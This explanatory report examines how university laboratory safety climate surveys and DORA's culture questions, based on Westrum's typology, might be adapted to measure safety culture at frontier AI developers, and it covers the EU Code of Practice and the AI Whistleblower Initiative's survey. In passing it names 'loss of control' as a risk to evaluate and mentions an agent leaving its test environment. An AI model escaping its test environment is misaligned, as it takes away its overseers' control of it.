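# Adapting university laboratory safety surveys and the DORA culture questions for frontier AI developers

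## What culture questionnaires measure, and why AI developers are being asked about culture

A safety culture questionnaire is a list of statements about working life, such as "colleagues report their mistakes" or "managers put deadlines ahead of precautions". Staff rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers combine the ratings into scores for a team, site or company. Hospitals, airlines and factories have used these questionnaires for decades, largely because serious accidents are too rare to track workplace safety by counting them. Regulators, auditors and campaigners have recently begun to want similar evidence from frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models.

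Nobody seems to have built a culture questionnaire for frontier AI developers and tested it on their staff, so anyone who wants one has to start from a questionnaire made for another kind of workplace. Two candidates are the surveys that researchers wrote for university laboratories after serious chemistry accidents and the six statements about culture that the DORA research program uses to study software teams.

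### Culture, climate and the reach of a survey

Safety culture means the lasting values, habits and assumptions that shape how an organisation deals with danger. Safety climate is narrower, covering only how staff perceive the organisation's treatment of safety, in policy and practice, at a given time. Questionnaires measure climate. Staff can report whether their manager thanked the last person who halted a test. They are much less able to report assumptions so familiar that nobody states them, and they cannot know what the leadership will do when a worrying result threatens to delay a launch.

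If a company has a frightening incident and its chief executive writes to everyone about caution, agreement with the survey statement "management takes safety seriously" may rise within a week, even though the company still decides on releases exactly as before. That would be a change in climate without, as far as anyone can tell, a change in culture.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from past technological disasters, argues that a company cannot simply install a safety culture. It argues that safety cultures grow out of organisational and social dynamics, and that their elements do not reduce risk by a predictable amount. If that is right, a board can infer from a good score that staff probably feel able to use the company's safeguards, but not that the safeguards work.

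The Health Foundation, a British health charity, describes a culture survey used once and on its own as only a snapshot. It recommends repeating the survey alongside other measures, particularly at risky times, such as when junior doctors rotate between posts. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a pilot assessment of cybersecurity culture at a safety-critical industrial organisation, combined a short questionnaire with interviews.

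### From one statement to a score

Each statement or question in a questionnaire is called an item. *Safety First* (2026) studies AI use at work and psychological safety, the sense that one can take a risk in front of colleagues without bad consequences. It gives this sample item: "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed ideas." A common answer format, also used in the cybersecurity pilot, runs from 1 for "strongly disagree" through 3 for "neutral" to 5 for "strongly agree", so a respondent who ticks "agree" scores 4.

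A single answer is noisy. The respondent may have just come from a bad meeting, or may understand "safe" differently than the designer intended. Designers therefore write several items on the same topic and combine the answers. Such a set of items is called a scale. *Safety First* averages eleven items. If a scale has four items and a respondent answers 4, 5, 4 and 3, the score is 16 divided by 4, or 4.0. If agreement with an item would be bad news ("people here hide their mistakes"), the analyst first reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4. The team's score is usually the average of its members' scores, which can hide differences between them. In a team with a score of 3.5, everyone may have scored near 3.5, or half may have scored 5 and the other half 2.

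Averaging only makes sense if the items belong together. Internal consistency is how closely the answers to them vary together across respondents, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For items with equal spread, alpha depends on just two quantities, the number of items *k* and the average correlation between pairs of items *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80. Eleven items with an average correlation of only 0.25 give 0.79, so a long scale can have an acceptable alpha even when its items are weakly correlated. Many researchers treat about 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value. A very high alpha isn't necessarily good either, since the easiest way to get one is to ask the same question in several wordings.

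A high alpha also doesn't show that the score matters. Five items about canteen food could reach 0.90. A safety manager wants a score with predictive value, meaning that it is strongly related to outcomes such as injuries, incidents or failed software changes. Researchers often express this relationship as a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Scores collected before the outcomes are better evidence, because an accident may shape the answers of staff who fill in the questionnaire afterwards. Outcomes taken from records are also better evidence than those reported by respondents. Gloomy respondents may report both a poor climate and many near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and this tendency alone can produce a correlation.

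In health care, belief in a link between safety culture and harm is strong enough to guide policy. Safer Care Victoria's *Victorian Safety Culture Guide* (2025), written for hospital boards and executives in the Australian state, treats safety culture as a key measure for catching early signs of harm. Hospitals can test the link against harm recorded on many wards, but no one appears to have tested it at frontier AI developers.

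### What staff at a frontier AI developer do

Whether a survey item fits these companies depends on the work they do. Engineers first train a neural network on enormous amounts of data, using large clusters of chips, then train it further to shape how it responds. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, that encode what the model has learned. A company usually has more than one such model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists saved intermediate versions, internal research models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

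Other staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), summarises what the European Union expects here. Developers should always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capability
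- harmful manipulation of people

The methods include benchmarks, red teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and uplift studies (which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help). A growing part of this work concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code interpreter or internet access.

Security staff protect the weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen. Under the European scheme, managers deciding on a release compare the estimated risks with limits the company set in advance, and proceed only if every risk is acceptable. After release, engineers may switch on a new tool or relax a filter, and either change can alter the risk even though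 the model itself stays the same. The company must report serious incidents, and has five days to do so for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Most work at an AI developer happens at a keyboard, so a survey item about protective goggles doesn't apply, but one about reporting mistakes does. A less obvious difference from university laboratories is that the person who takes a shortcut at an AI developer is seldom the person who would get hurt.

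### Who is asking about culture

The idea that developers should give evidence about their culture predates any official text. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies should have to show regulators that their activities keep risks below set thresholds. The organisational evidence would include safety culture, information security and the capacity to respond to emergencies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a reason for asking staff about culture. Senior managers make the big decisions about risk, but people several levels below them create, influence and notice it. Someone at an AI developer may also discover a new danger by chance, and it matters a great deal whether that person speaks up.

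The most consequential request comes from the European Union. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of that chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed its obligations would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies.

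In Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories undertake to "promote a healthy risk culture". ("Risk culture" is the usual phrase in finance and corporate governance for what other industries call safety culture.) Seven examples of indicators follow, and the fourth does name anonymous staff surveys. Such surveys should find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework, the policy that sets out how it will manage severe risks. The other six concern:

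- a clear message from the leadership
- open challenge of decisions about risk
- incentives and independence for the staff who assess risk
- internal reporting channels that people use and that lead to action
- yearly notice of the whistleblower policy
- no retaliation against people who inform the authorities

A survey is therefore an example rather than a requirement. The list joins its items with "and/or", so a company could point to other indicators instead. The measure also does not specify which questions to ask, how often to ask them or what result would count as healthy. On a narrow reading, three questions would be enough, but they would not show whether anyone acts on a concern after it is raised. The Code covers that under a separate indicator, which a company would have to document partly from its own case records. The Health Foundation also advises against making culture surveys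 compulsory. In its experience, they open up discussion because staff choose to engage with them rather than because a manager or regulator tells them to.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Three of the criteria concern culture: the tone set by the leadership, risk culture in daily work, and speak-up culture. The median company scored 18% overall. On risk culture, eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower, while NVIDIA scored 75% for commitments to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Scores on speak-up culture varied more widely. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 90%, and Microsoft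 and xAI each scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework had a whistleblower policy but no promise against retaliation.

These scores measure what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the documentation that its framework had led people to expect. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. For Anthropic, they scored a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The only staff survey among the culture commitments they quote is one that xAI might hold on how employees expect AI to develop, which has little to do with safety climate.

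Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts, with secure access to confidential records and staff, audit each AI company as a whole. The audit would cover its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, including safety culture. They note that outside assessors of AI companies rarely look at culture today. Because culture changes slowly, they would assess it in depth at intervals and keep continuous monitoring for things that change daily, such as software settings. An appendix presents a ladder of organisational cultures that runs from "pathological" to "generative". Both terms come from the sociologist Ron Westrum, who called an organisation generative if information reaches those who need it and bad news leads to inquiry. The DORA statements are also based on his typology. An auditor who used the ladder would still need a method for placing a company on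 it, and interviews alone make it hard to compare companies with each other or to compare one company's results from year to year.

Of the efforts so far, only the one by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) puts its questions directly to employees across several companies. AIWI is a non-profit that works on protections for people who raise concerns about AI. It had earlier campaigned for companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. When that campaign launched, five of the six companies it targeted had not done so, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. The Future of Life Institute has also asked about these policies, but its questions go to the companies themselves. Its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records, for instance, companies' answers on whether former employees and contractors have fewer channels or weaker protection than current staff.

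AIWI's survey is open to anyone employed at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes about ten. It covers awareness of concerns that someone could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through controlled entry points, includes small questions that only an insider could answer, and removes contradictory responses.

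AIWI promises a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Any results will need careful interpretation because people with a grievance have more reason than others to take part. Respondents can also leave out their employer, so the answers may not support a score for any one company, though AIWI says it does not want to rank companies anyway. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but later explains that it monitors metadata on how respondents complete the survey, which might deter nervous employees from taking part. The survey is also narrower than safety climate because it leaves out most of the daily work of training, testing and securing models.

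### The missing scale

Searches found no validated safety climate scale for AI developers, though a company may well have one in private use. The nearest published work concerns organisations that use AI. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) validates a set of leadership scales for what it calls AI-native organisations, using about 200 respondents. One scale, "Open AI Voice and Dissent", has an internal consistency of about 0.76. Others cover seeking help with AI and judging when to rely on it. A developer could borrow from the items on dissent, but the scales do not cover stolen weights, a botched evaluation or an agent that leaves its test environment.

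Adapting an existing questionnaire is normal practice in such a case. The questionnaire in the cybersecurity pilot, for example, combined dimensions selected from two validated questionnaires and was revised after comments from colleagues. However, evidence about a questionnaire's internal consistency and predictive value comes from particular wordings and respondents, and may not apply when either changes.

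### Two places to start

The university laboratory surveys come from research groups, and much of a frontier AI developer is made up of research groups too. In both settings people try things that nobody has tried before, often under a senior researcher whose attitude matters more than the written rules, and the desire for results and recognition competes with caution. The surveys also include items about specific equipment and procedures, which show how their designers connected a general idea of safety to the actual dangers in a laboratory.

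DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) studies teams that write and run software, which make up much of the rest of an AI developer. Its six culture statements concern how information travels, including whether people share responsibility and what happens to someone who brings bad news. The statements mention no hazards, so they need little adaptation. DORA's researchers have also related them to outcomes that AI developers already record, such as how often software changes fail.

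## The university laboratory surveys: accidents, questions and findings

Researchers began to survey safety in university laboratories in earnest after two accidents in American chemistry departments: a fatal fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and an explosion at Texas Tech University. Many of the surveys' questions about supervision, training, protective clothing and reporting mishaps correspond to something that went wrong at one of these universities.

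### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, was working with a large quantity of tert-butyllithium, a chemical that catches fire in air. It spilled and set her clothes on fire. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) traces the causes well beyond Sangji's technique. Her supervisor, the chemist Patrick Harran, knew she had little experience working independently and said he had not trained her to handle such chemicals. A postdoctoral researcher who may have given her some general guidance did not follow the manufacturer's safety instructions and did not believe he had ever read them. University policy did not require protective equipment. Safety officers knew researchers wore it inconsistently but had no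 power to penalise anyone.

The fire followed several warnings. Two months earlier, an internal inspection of Harran's laboratory had found people working without lab coats, and California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, later cited UCLA for not acting on the finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*. A week before the fire, an experiment in another UCLA laboratory cut and burned a graduate student's face and neck, the Los Angeles Times reported in *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*. Ménard and Trant count two similar accidents in the preceding 14 months that the university had failed to report to Cal/OSHA.

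Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875. The Daily Bruin (2011) reported that the university then increased its inspections and, in early 2011, founded a Center for Laboratory Safety to study which safety practices work. At the end of that year, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents, with felonies. The Los Angeles Times (2012) said these were probably the first such charges over an academic laboratory accident in the United States. Prosecutors dropped the case against the Regents in July 2012 in return for better safety measures and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, according to the Daily Bruin's *DA reaches settlement with UC Regents in UCLA lab fire case* (2012).

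### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech lost three fingers and injured an eye when the compound he was stirring detonated. His group was making new explosive compounds for a federally funded project on detecting explosives. The fullest account is *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a case study by the Chemical Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

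The project's two principal investigators (the academics who head university research groups and are responsible for their work) had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch. They told some of the students about it and assumed that the senior ones would tell newcomers. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. If a survey had asked them whether they understood the safety rules, they might well have confidently said yes.

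The injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring needed material for several tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they made about 10 grams at once, roughly a hundred times the limit. They did not consult the principal investigators, and no written rule of the laboratory, department or university required them to. Small amounts of the compound did not explode on impact when wet, and the students assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way. The injured student wore goggles while he crushed clumps in the powder, then took the goggles off and walked away. When he came back to stir the powder once more, it exploded.

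The Chemical Safety Board put much of the blame on weak oversight. Texas Tech had modelled its safety plan on a federal standard for exposure to toxic chemicals, which covers little about explosions. The department had not recorded attendance at its general safety course since 2002. Most of its graduate students received no safety instruction except a 1991 video made for undergraduates.

The people with safety expertise also lacked the authority to intervene. Inspectors often found violations in the department's 118 laboratories and told the principal investigator and the head of department, but often nothing changed. The university's safety office regarded itself as a "consultant" and could not close a laboratory. It reported to the vice president for administration and finance, not directly to anyone with power over the professors. Some principal investigators saw violation notices as "building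 a case" against them.

Two earlier events in the same research groups had gone largely unnoticed. In 2007 a reaction began banging loudly, and the student running it fled. In the other event, a student confused the units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The principal investigator learned of this at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into safer portions. The student who later lost his fingers watched him do it. Nobody reported this near miss outside the research groups, and some members heard of the two events only after the 2010 explosion.

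Afterwards, Texas Tech had its safety office report to the vice president for research, who controls internal research funding. The principal investigators cut the limit to 50 milligrams. The Board asked the university to set up a reporting system for incidents and near misses.

### From investigations to surveys

The chemical industry had a 550-page handbook on evaluating hazards, but the Board saw that research laboratories, at Texas Tech and elsewhere, had nothing comparable for their constantly changing work. The Board therefore asked the American Chemical Society (ACS), the professional body for chemists, to write guidance for these laboratories.

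The society already had a task force on safety culture, which published *Creating Safety Cultures in Academic Institutions* in 2012. *From Survey to Action* (Raju, Utrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task force described a strong safety culture as one with clear leadership and accountability, continuing education, learning from incidents, collaboration between researchers and safety staff, and lasting support from the institution. *Safe Science* (National Academies, 2014) describes an ideal culture in which everyone, up to the highest level of the organisation, "naturally" gives safe practices top priority.

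The word "naturally" describes a habit of mind, which an inspector can't check the way they can check a fume cupboard. Universities that wanted to know how far they were from the ideal began to survey their researchers. In 2014 the University of Maryland published its "Expectations for Conducting Safe Research", then surveyed its researchers and compared their answers with those expectations (University of Maryland, 2021). Many other surveys lack such a standard for interpreting their results.

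### Lists of questions

The largest survey came from the Center for Laboratory Safety, which UCLA had founded after the fire and which later became part of the wider University of California (UC). In 2012 the centre put almost 100 questions to scientists with the help of Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, a safety software company. About 2,400 people responded, most of them in the United States and Britain. *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, in Scientific American, explains that the organisers sent the survey to scientists registered on nature.com and to research leaders, whom they encouraged to pass it on. The respondents are therefore not a random sample. Some safety specialists thought the survey too broad to support definite conclusions but accepted it as a starting point.

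The centre's researchers later compared 991 academic, 133 government and 120 industry respondents, all from the United States, in an article published online in 2015 and in print in 2016. UCLA summarised the article in *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015).

Other surveys are smaller and more local. In *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories*, Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022) sent up to 45 questions to about 150 principal investigators and received 31 responses. They wanted one response per laboratory, so each principal investigator in effect reported on their own leadership. In *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, members of the University of Virginia's chemical engineering department describe a survey of their graduate researchers.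 Seventy per cent of the researchers completed it, rating statements on a seven-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

The survey by Raju and colleagues, published in June 2026, comes from the University of Cincinnati. A council of researchers and safety administrators wrote the questions, and experts reviewed them. The council received 1,340 responses, but the analysis covers only the 245 people who said they currently worked in a laboratory. Of these, 40% were faculty members and 35% were graduate students.

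None of these surveys yields a single safety climate score, and the Cincinnati survey was not meant to. Raju and colleagues reasonably did not calculate Cronbach's alpha, because most of their questions concerned practices and categories, such as whether a laboratory writes down its near misses, rather than degrees of one attitude. They also acknowledge that they did not pilot the questionnaire on a separate group or validate it fully. A pilot might have revealed that the question about risk was unclear to some people, who answered it by writing that they did not understand it.

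### Scales

Other researchers tried to build scales. For her 2011 dissertation, *A multi-site pilot test study to measure safety climate in the university*, which preceded a 2013 article with colleagues, Gutierrez surveyed 971 people at five American universities. She wanted a standard questionnaire that universities could use to compare themselves with each other, and she examined its internal consistency and validity. She studied the university as a workplace, not only its laboratories. She argued that a measure of climate is more useful at universities because detectable injuries and illnesses are rare there. Their rarity also makes it hard to check the measure against actual injuries and illnesses.

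Two accidents at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) in 2005 injured nobody but caused large financial losses. EPFL then required every research unit to name a safety coordinator. *Measuring the safety climate of academic laboratories to improve safety behaviours* (Stricker, Gerweck and Meyer, 2019) reports a survey of these coordinators. *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part I* (2023) develops a statistical model from the answers of 993 people at several universities.

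That model is based on factor analysis. An exploratory factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, which suggests that they reflect something in common, called a factor. A confirmatory analysis starts with a proposed grouping and tests how well it fits the answers. The EPFL model has three factors. Its developers calculated a weight for each variable and combined the results into one number for safety climate. A safety officer can place this number in one of several broad bands and include it in a laboratory's risk assessment. This is convenient, but a laboratory with good training and an absent professor could get the same number as one with poor training and an attentive professor.

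*Development and validation of biosafety climate scale and survey-based analyses* used the same two kinds of factor analysis to build a scale for biological laboratories at US public universities. Marin, Muñoz-Osuna and colleagues (2019) designed the questionnaire in *Chemistry laboratory safety climate survey (CLASS)* for students. They cite the ACS report and accidents at Yale, Princeton and Bristol.

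Borrowing only some of a scale's questions, or rewording them, weakens the evidence behind the scale. A list can be changed with less loss, but there is no evidence that its questions can be combined into a score. Both lists and scales can mix general questions, which would make sense in any workplace, with context-specific ones, which name particular equipment, procedures or hazards. Keiser and Payne (2018) compared these two types of question.

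### What the questions ask

Despite their different origins, the surveys return to much the same themes. The table gives examples, with quotation marks around original wording.

| Theme | Sample question or statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment of the principal investigator | Whether the professor supports taking time for safety tasks | Stricker and colleagues |
| Supervision | "I feel comfortable asking for help or oversight when planning my work" | AIChE |
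| Training | "I receive adequate safety training to assure a safe work environment in the lab" | AIChE |
| Written procedures | Whether the laboratory uses standard operating procedures | Raju and colleagues |
| Protective equipment | "I am provided the appropriate personal protective equipment in my work" | AIChE |
| Audits | Whether safety audits are helpful | Raju and colleagues |
| Reporting | "I feel comfortable raising or reporting safety issues to faculty and others" | AIChE |
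| Perceived risk | "describe the level of risk of the work conducted in your laboratory" | Raju and colleagues |

What a question can detect depends on its wording. The Virginia statement on protective equipment, for example, would have missed the problem at Texas Tech, where the student had goggles but took them off. A question about how often people wear their goggles would have been more likely to reveal it.

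**The principal investigator.** In Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?*, 40% of the UC respondents who had a supervisor said that this person did not regularly check whether they were working safely. The average safety climate score in Gutierrez's survey was 3.92 out of 5, but the two lowest-scoring dimensions were the commitment of departments and supervisors to safety, and acknowledgement of safety performance. The low score for acknowledgement suggests that people who work safely are seldom told so.

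According to UCLA's summary, 72% of junior academic researchers whose principal investigator did not actively support safety had witnessed or experienced three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose principal investigator actively checked on safety. Both percentages are surprisingly high, given that only 30% of all survey respondents said they had witnessed even one major injury. The figures cover different groups, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the 72% and 36% may refer to a narrower group than the summary suggests. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

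**Training.** Only 60% of the UC respondents said they had received training on the specific hazards they worked with. Two-fifths thought that safety training was more about complying with regulations than about making the laboratory safer. At Cincinnati, 88% of those who had used the university's online training found it helpful and sufficient, though a quarter of respondents had trouble finding it. Raju and colleagues counted replies such as "moderately" as a no when calculating the 88%. In the same survey, 81% of graduate students said they had been offered training for their particular laboratory when they started, compared with 55% of faculty members and 54% of staff.

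**Written procedures.** Standard operating procedures are step-by-step instructions for a task. At Cincinnati, 85% of respondents said their laboratory used them (91% of graduate students and 69% of staff). About 90% of the academic laboratories surveyed by Ezenwa and colleagues had them for potentially hazardous activities. Only about 70% had a standard safety review for new or modified experiments, the step nobody took at Texas Tech before making the larger batch.

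In the UC survey, almost two-thirds of British scientists said they used their organisation's approved form to assess risks before an experiment, compared with a quarter of Americans. British authorities require such assessments, so a large difference in answers can come from the law rather than from how much people care about safety. The same could happen with a questionnaire given to staff in several countries.

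**Protective equipment.** Ménard and Trant give the results of the American comparison for protective equipment and for assessing risk:

| Practice reported by respondents | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk before experiments | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

Academic researchers come last on all three. The answers are self-reported, and people who know they should wear eye protection may exaggerate how often they do. Ménard and Trant suspect that observers in the laboratory would record lower figures.

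**Audits.** Of the Cincinnati respondents familiar with safety audits, 89% found them helpful. Most of those who did not were faculty members. Critics complained that the audits were adversarial and not thorough enough, and even supporters wanted auditors to stop marking laboratories down for building faults that researchers can't repair. Two-thirds of the UC respondents believed that inspections improved safety, and senior scientists were more likely to think so than junior ones.

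**Reporting.** At Cincinnati, 68% of respondents said their laboratory documented near misses. Raju and colleagues describe this as 68% of laboratories, but the proportion of laboratories could be different because several respondents may have worked in the same one. In the UC survey, more than a quarter of junior researchers had suffered an injury they did not report to their supervisor. In Ezenwa and colleagues' survey, only about half of the academic respondents knew of a database of safety incidents in their department.

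### Feeling safe

In nearly all of these surveys, large majorities say their laboratory is safe. Scientific American reports that 86% said so in the UC survey, although just under half had been injured at work. The injuries ranged from animal bites to inhaling chemicals, and most were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks. Some people apparently didn't count such injuries against their laboratory because they saw them as part of the job. One scientist who had been scratched by a monkey wrote that this was bound to happen however careful one was.

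At Cincinnati an even higher share, 96%, called their laboratory safe, although 52% described its risk as moderate or high. Respondents described the risk in their own words, and Raju and colleagues sorted the descriptions into three levels. An outside reviewer agreed with 230 of the 231 classifications. Feeling safe had almost no relation to the level of risk, with between 90% and 97% of respondents feeling safe at each level. Raju and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who work with hazards every day come to see them as normal.

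These answers could reflect justified confidence rather than complacency. A laboratory can handle carcinogens and still be well run, and people who call it safe may be describing its precautions. Raju and colleagues had no inspection findings or incident records to show whether those precautions were in place. The UC result is somewhat stronger evidence of false confidence because the injuries had happened, although a person hurt years earlier in another laboratory could reasonably call the present one safe.

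*What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* (Bechtold, 2018) reports that Imke Schroeder, who led the UC comparison, told a 2018 conference that more than half of academic researchers underestimate their risk. That claim requires an independent estimate of the true risk. It may be based on the finding, described in UCLA's summary, that researchers rated their risk lower than their employers did. But employers have their own reasons to rate risks high, including the fear of being blamed later.

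Answers also differ by seniority. Faculty members at Cincinnati were more likely than graduate students to call their laboratory safe. In the UC survey, 36% of senior scientists but only 12% of junior ones said that safety was "paramount, and takes precedence over all other lab priorities". Around 40% of juniors said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of seniors. The seniors may not have been there to see it. At Cincinnati, faculty members made up 72% of those who spent fewer than ten hours a week in the laboratory. But time in the laboratory can't fully explain the differences between ranks, because Raju and colleagues found no link between hours worked and feeling safe. These differences make a department's average harder to interpret.

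### Do the answers predict accidents?

No published study appears to have measured safety climate in university laboratories and then followed the same laboratories' accident or inspection records. Ménard and Trant wrote in 2020 that concepts such as safety climate are of limited use until someone has checked them against the frequency of accidents, or at least against violations found by inspectors. Their claim that nobody had studied the correlation between safety attitudes and safety practices goes slightly too far, because the UC comparison found that academic researchers who believed they worked in a high-risk environment were more likely to follow the rules on protective equipment. But the same respondents reported both the belief and the behaviour.

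The association between attentive principal investigators and fewer injuries has the same weakness, because junior researchers reported on both in one sitting. Schroeder said the relationship was very strong but not necessarily causal. Khandan, Koohpaei and colleagues developed a safety climate questionnaire for universities in Iran and compared staff who had had an accident at work with staff who had not. The two groups differed significantly on management's commitment to safety and on working conditions. This is some evidence that the questionnaire measures something connected with accidents, but the accidents came before the answers and may have influenced them.

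Gutierrez checked the results another way, by sending each participating university's health and safety professionals a summary of the university's results. Overall, they found the results accurate. This is some evidence that the results are right, because these professionals know their institutions well. But it is still their opinion, and it is about the whole university rather than which laboratories will have accidents.

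Ménard and Trant describe a study in which undergraduates reported more knowledge and better attitudes after safety training, but no safer behaviour. This should worry anyone who hopes to reduce accidents by raising survey scores, because it shows that attitudes can improve while behaviour stays the same. It is only one study, however, and undergraduates in a teaching laboratory are not researchers, so it does not settle the matter.

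Studies of actual records lack climate scores. One analysed 574 accidents at 13 institutions in Colorado between 1966 and 1984, 81% of them in teaching laboratories. Researchers at Northwestern University used incident data from 2010 to 2017 to plan a campaign against hand injuries. The project closest to a long-term study of safety culture was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the anthropologist Susan Silbey and the university's head of safety planned to follow inspection records over seven years. Inspection records do not depend on anyone getting hurt, but researchers would need a survey alongside them too, to test whether climate scores have predictive value.

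Records of these accidents are poor. The Chemical Safety Board wrote in 2011 that it had gathered information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001. The later article from Virginia gives the same total for 2001 to 2018. Unless there were no incidents in the seven years after the Board's report, either the incidents were counted differently or one total is wrong. The Board also pointed out that the United States had no national system for reporting such incidents.

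Better reporting also raises the number of reported incidents. The Virginia department had received about three reports of incidents and near misses a year. After its survey, it told researchers that no event was too minor to report, added a reporting button to its website and gave laboratories codes to scan with a phone. It then received three to five reports a month, according to AIChE. The department considers this a major improvement, but a researcher who treated reports as a measure of danger would conclude that the laboratories had become more than ten times as dangerous. Serious injuries are harder to leave unreported, but this department had gone about 30 years without a major incident.

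## The DORA culture questions and their link to software reliability

The DORA culture questions have an advantage over the university laboratory surveys because DORA has for years asked each respondent about both culture and how well their software works. DORA grew out of DevOps, a movement to bring software developers closer to the operations staff who keep software running, and is now a research programme at Google Cloud. Its central claim about culture is that teams release software faster, and with fewer failures, when people share information and can deliver bad news safely. Much of the doubt about the evidence arises because the same respondents report both the culture and the software's performance.

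### Westrum's three types

DORA took its idea of a good culture from Ron Westrum, who studied the human side of accidents in fields such as aviation and health care. He drew up his typology of organisations in 1988 for a World Bank conference on system safety. *A typology of organisational cultures* (Westrum, 2004) presented it to medical readers.

Westrum defines culture as an organisation's pattern of responses to problems and opportunities. He classified organisations by how they handle information, partly because failures to pass it on figure in many major accidents. On 11 September 2001, for example, New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse but did not tell the firefighters inside, many of whom died. He also chose this basis because he considered information flow a good indicator of how the rest of an organisation works. In his view, whatever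 helps information flow also tends to help people cooperate, solve problems and work safely.

Westrum argues that leaders create the culture mostly through what they reward and punish. Leaders who care most about their own power produce what he calls a pathological organisation, where people hoard information or use it against rivals. For example, in 2003 the chief actuary of Medicare, the American health insurance programme, produced budget estimates that disturbed the administration, and his superior threatened to fire him if he talked about them. Leaders preoccupied with rules and departmental territory produce a bureaucratic organisation, where information goes through the standard channels even in a crisis. Leaders who concentrate on the mission produce a generative organisation, where staff get information to whoever needs it, through back channels if necessary.

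DORA publishes the typology in this form:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Power | Rules | Performance |
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| Messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibilities | Shirked | Narrow | Risks are shared |
| Bridging | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Failure leads to | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
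| Novelty | Crushed | Leads to problems | Implemented |

"Messengers" are people who bring bad news, and "bridging" means working across departments. After a failure, a bureaucratic organisation looks for the guilty person and punishes them fairly, while people in a generative one try to find out what in the system let it happen.

Westrum also expected the three types of organisation to respond differently to signs of trouble. He lists six responses: suppression, encapsulation, public relations, a local fix, a global fix and inquiry. He associates suppression with pathological organisations, and global fixes and inquiry with generative ones. His model of inquiry is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts. After a urologist noticed two wrong biopsy results, the hospital checked 279 biopsies and found 20 errors. It then hired consultants to examine about 6,000 more, informed the state authorities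 and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. His example of encapsulation is a report on the crash of an ATR-72 airliner in Italy, which was written so carefully to avoid blame that no worldwide alert followed. Another ATR-72 later crashed in Illinois, and Westrum thinks the missing alert may have contributed.

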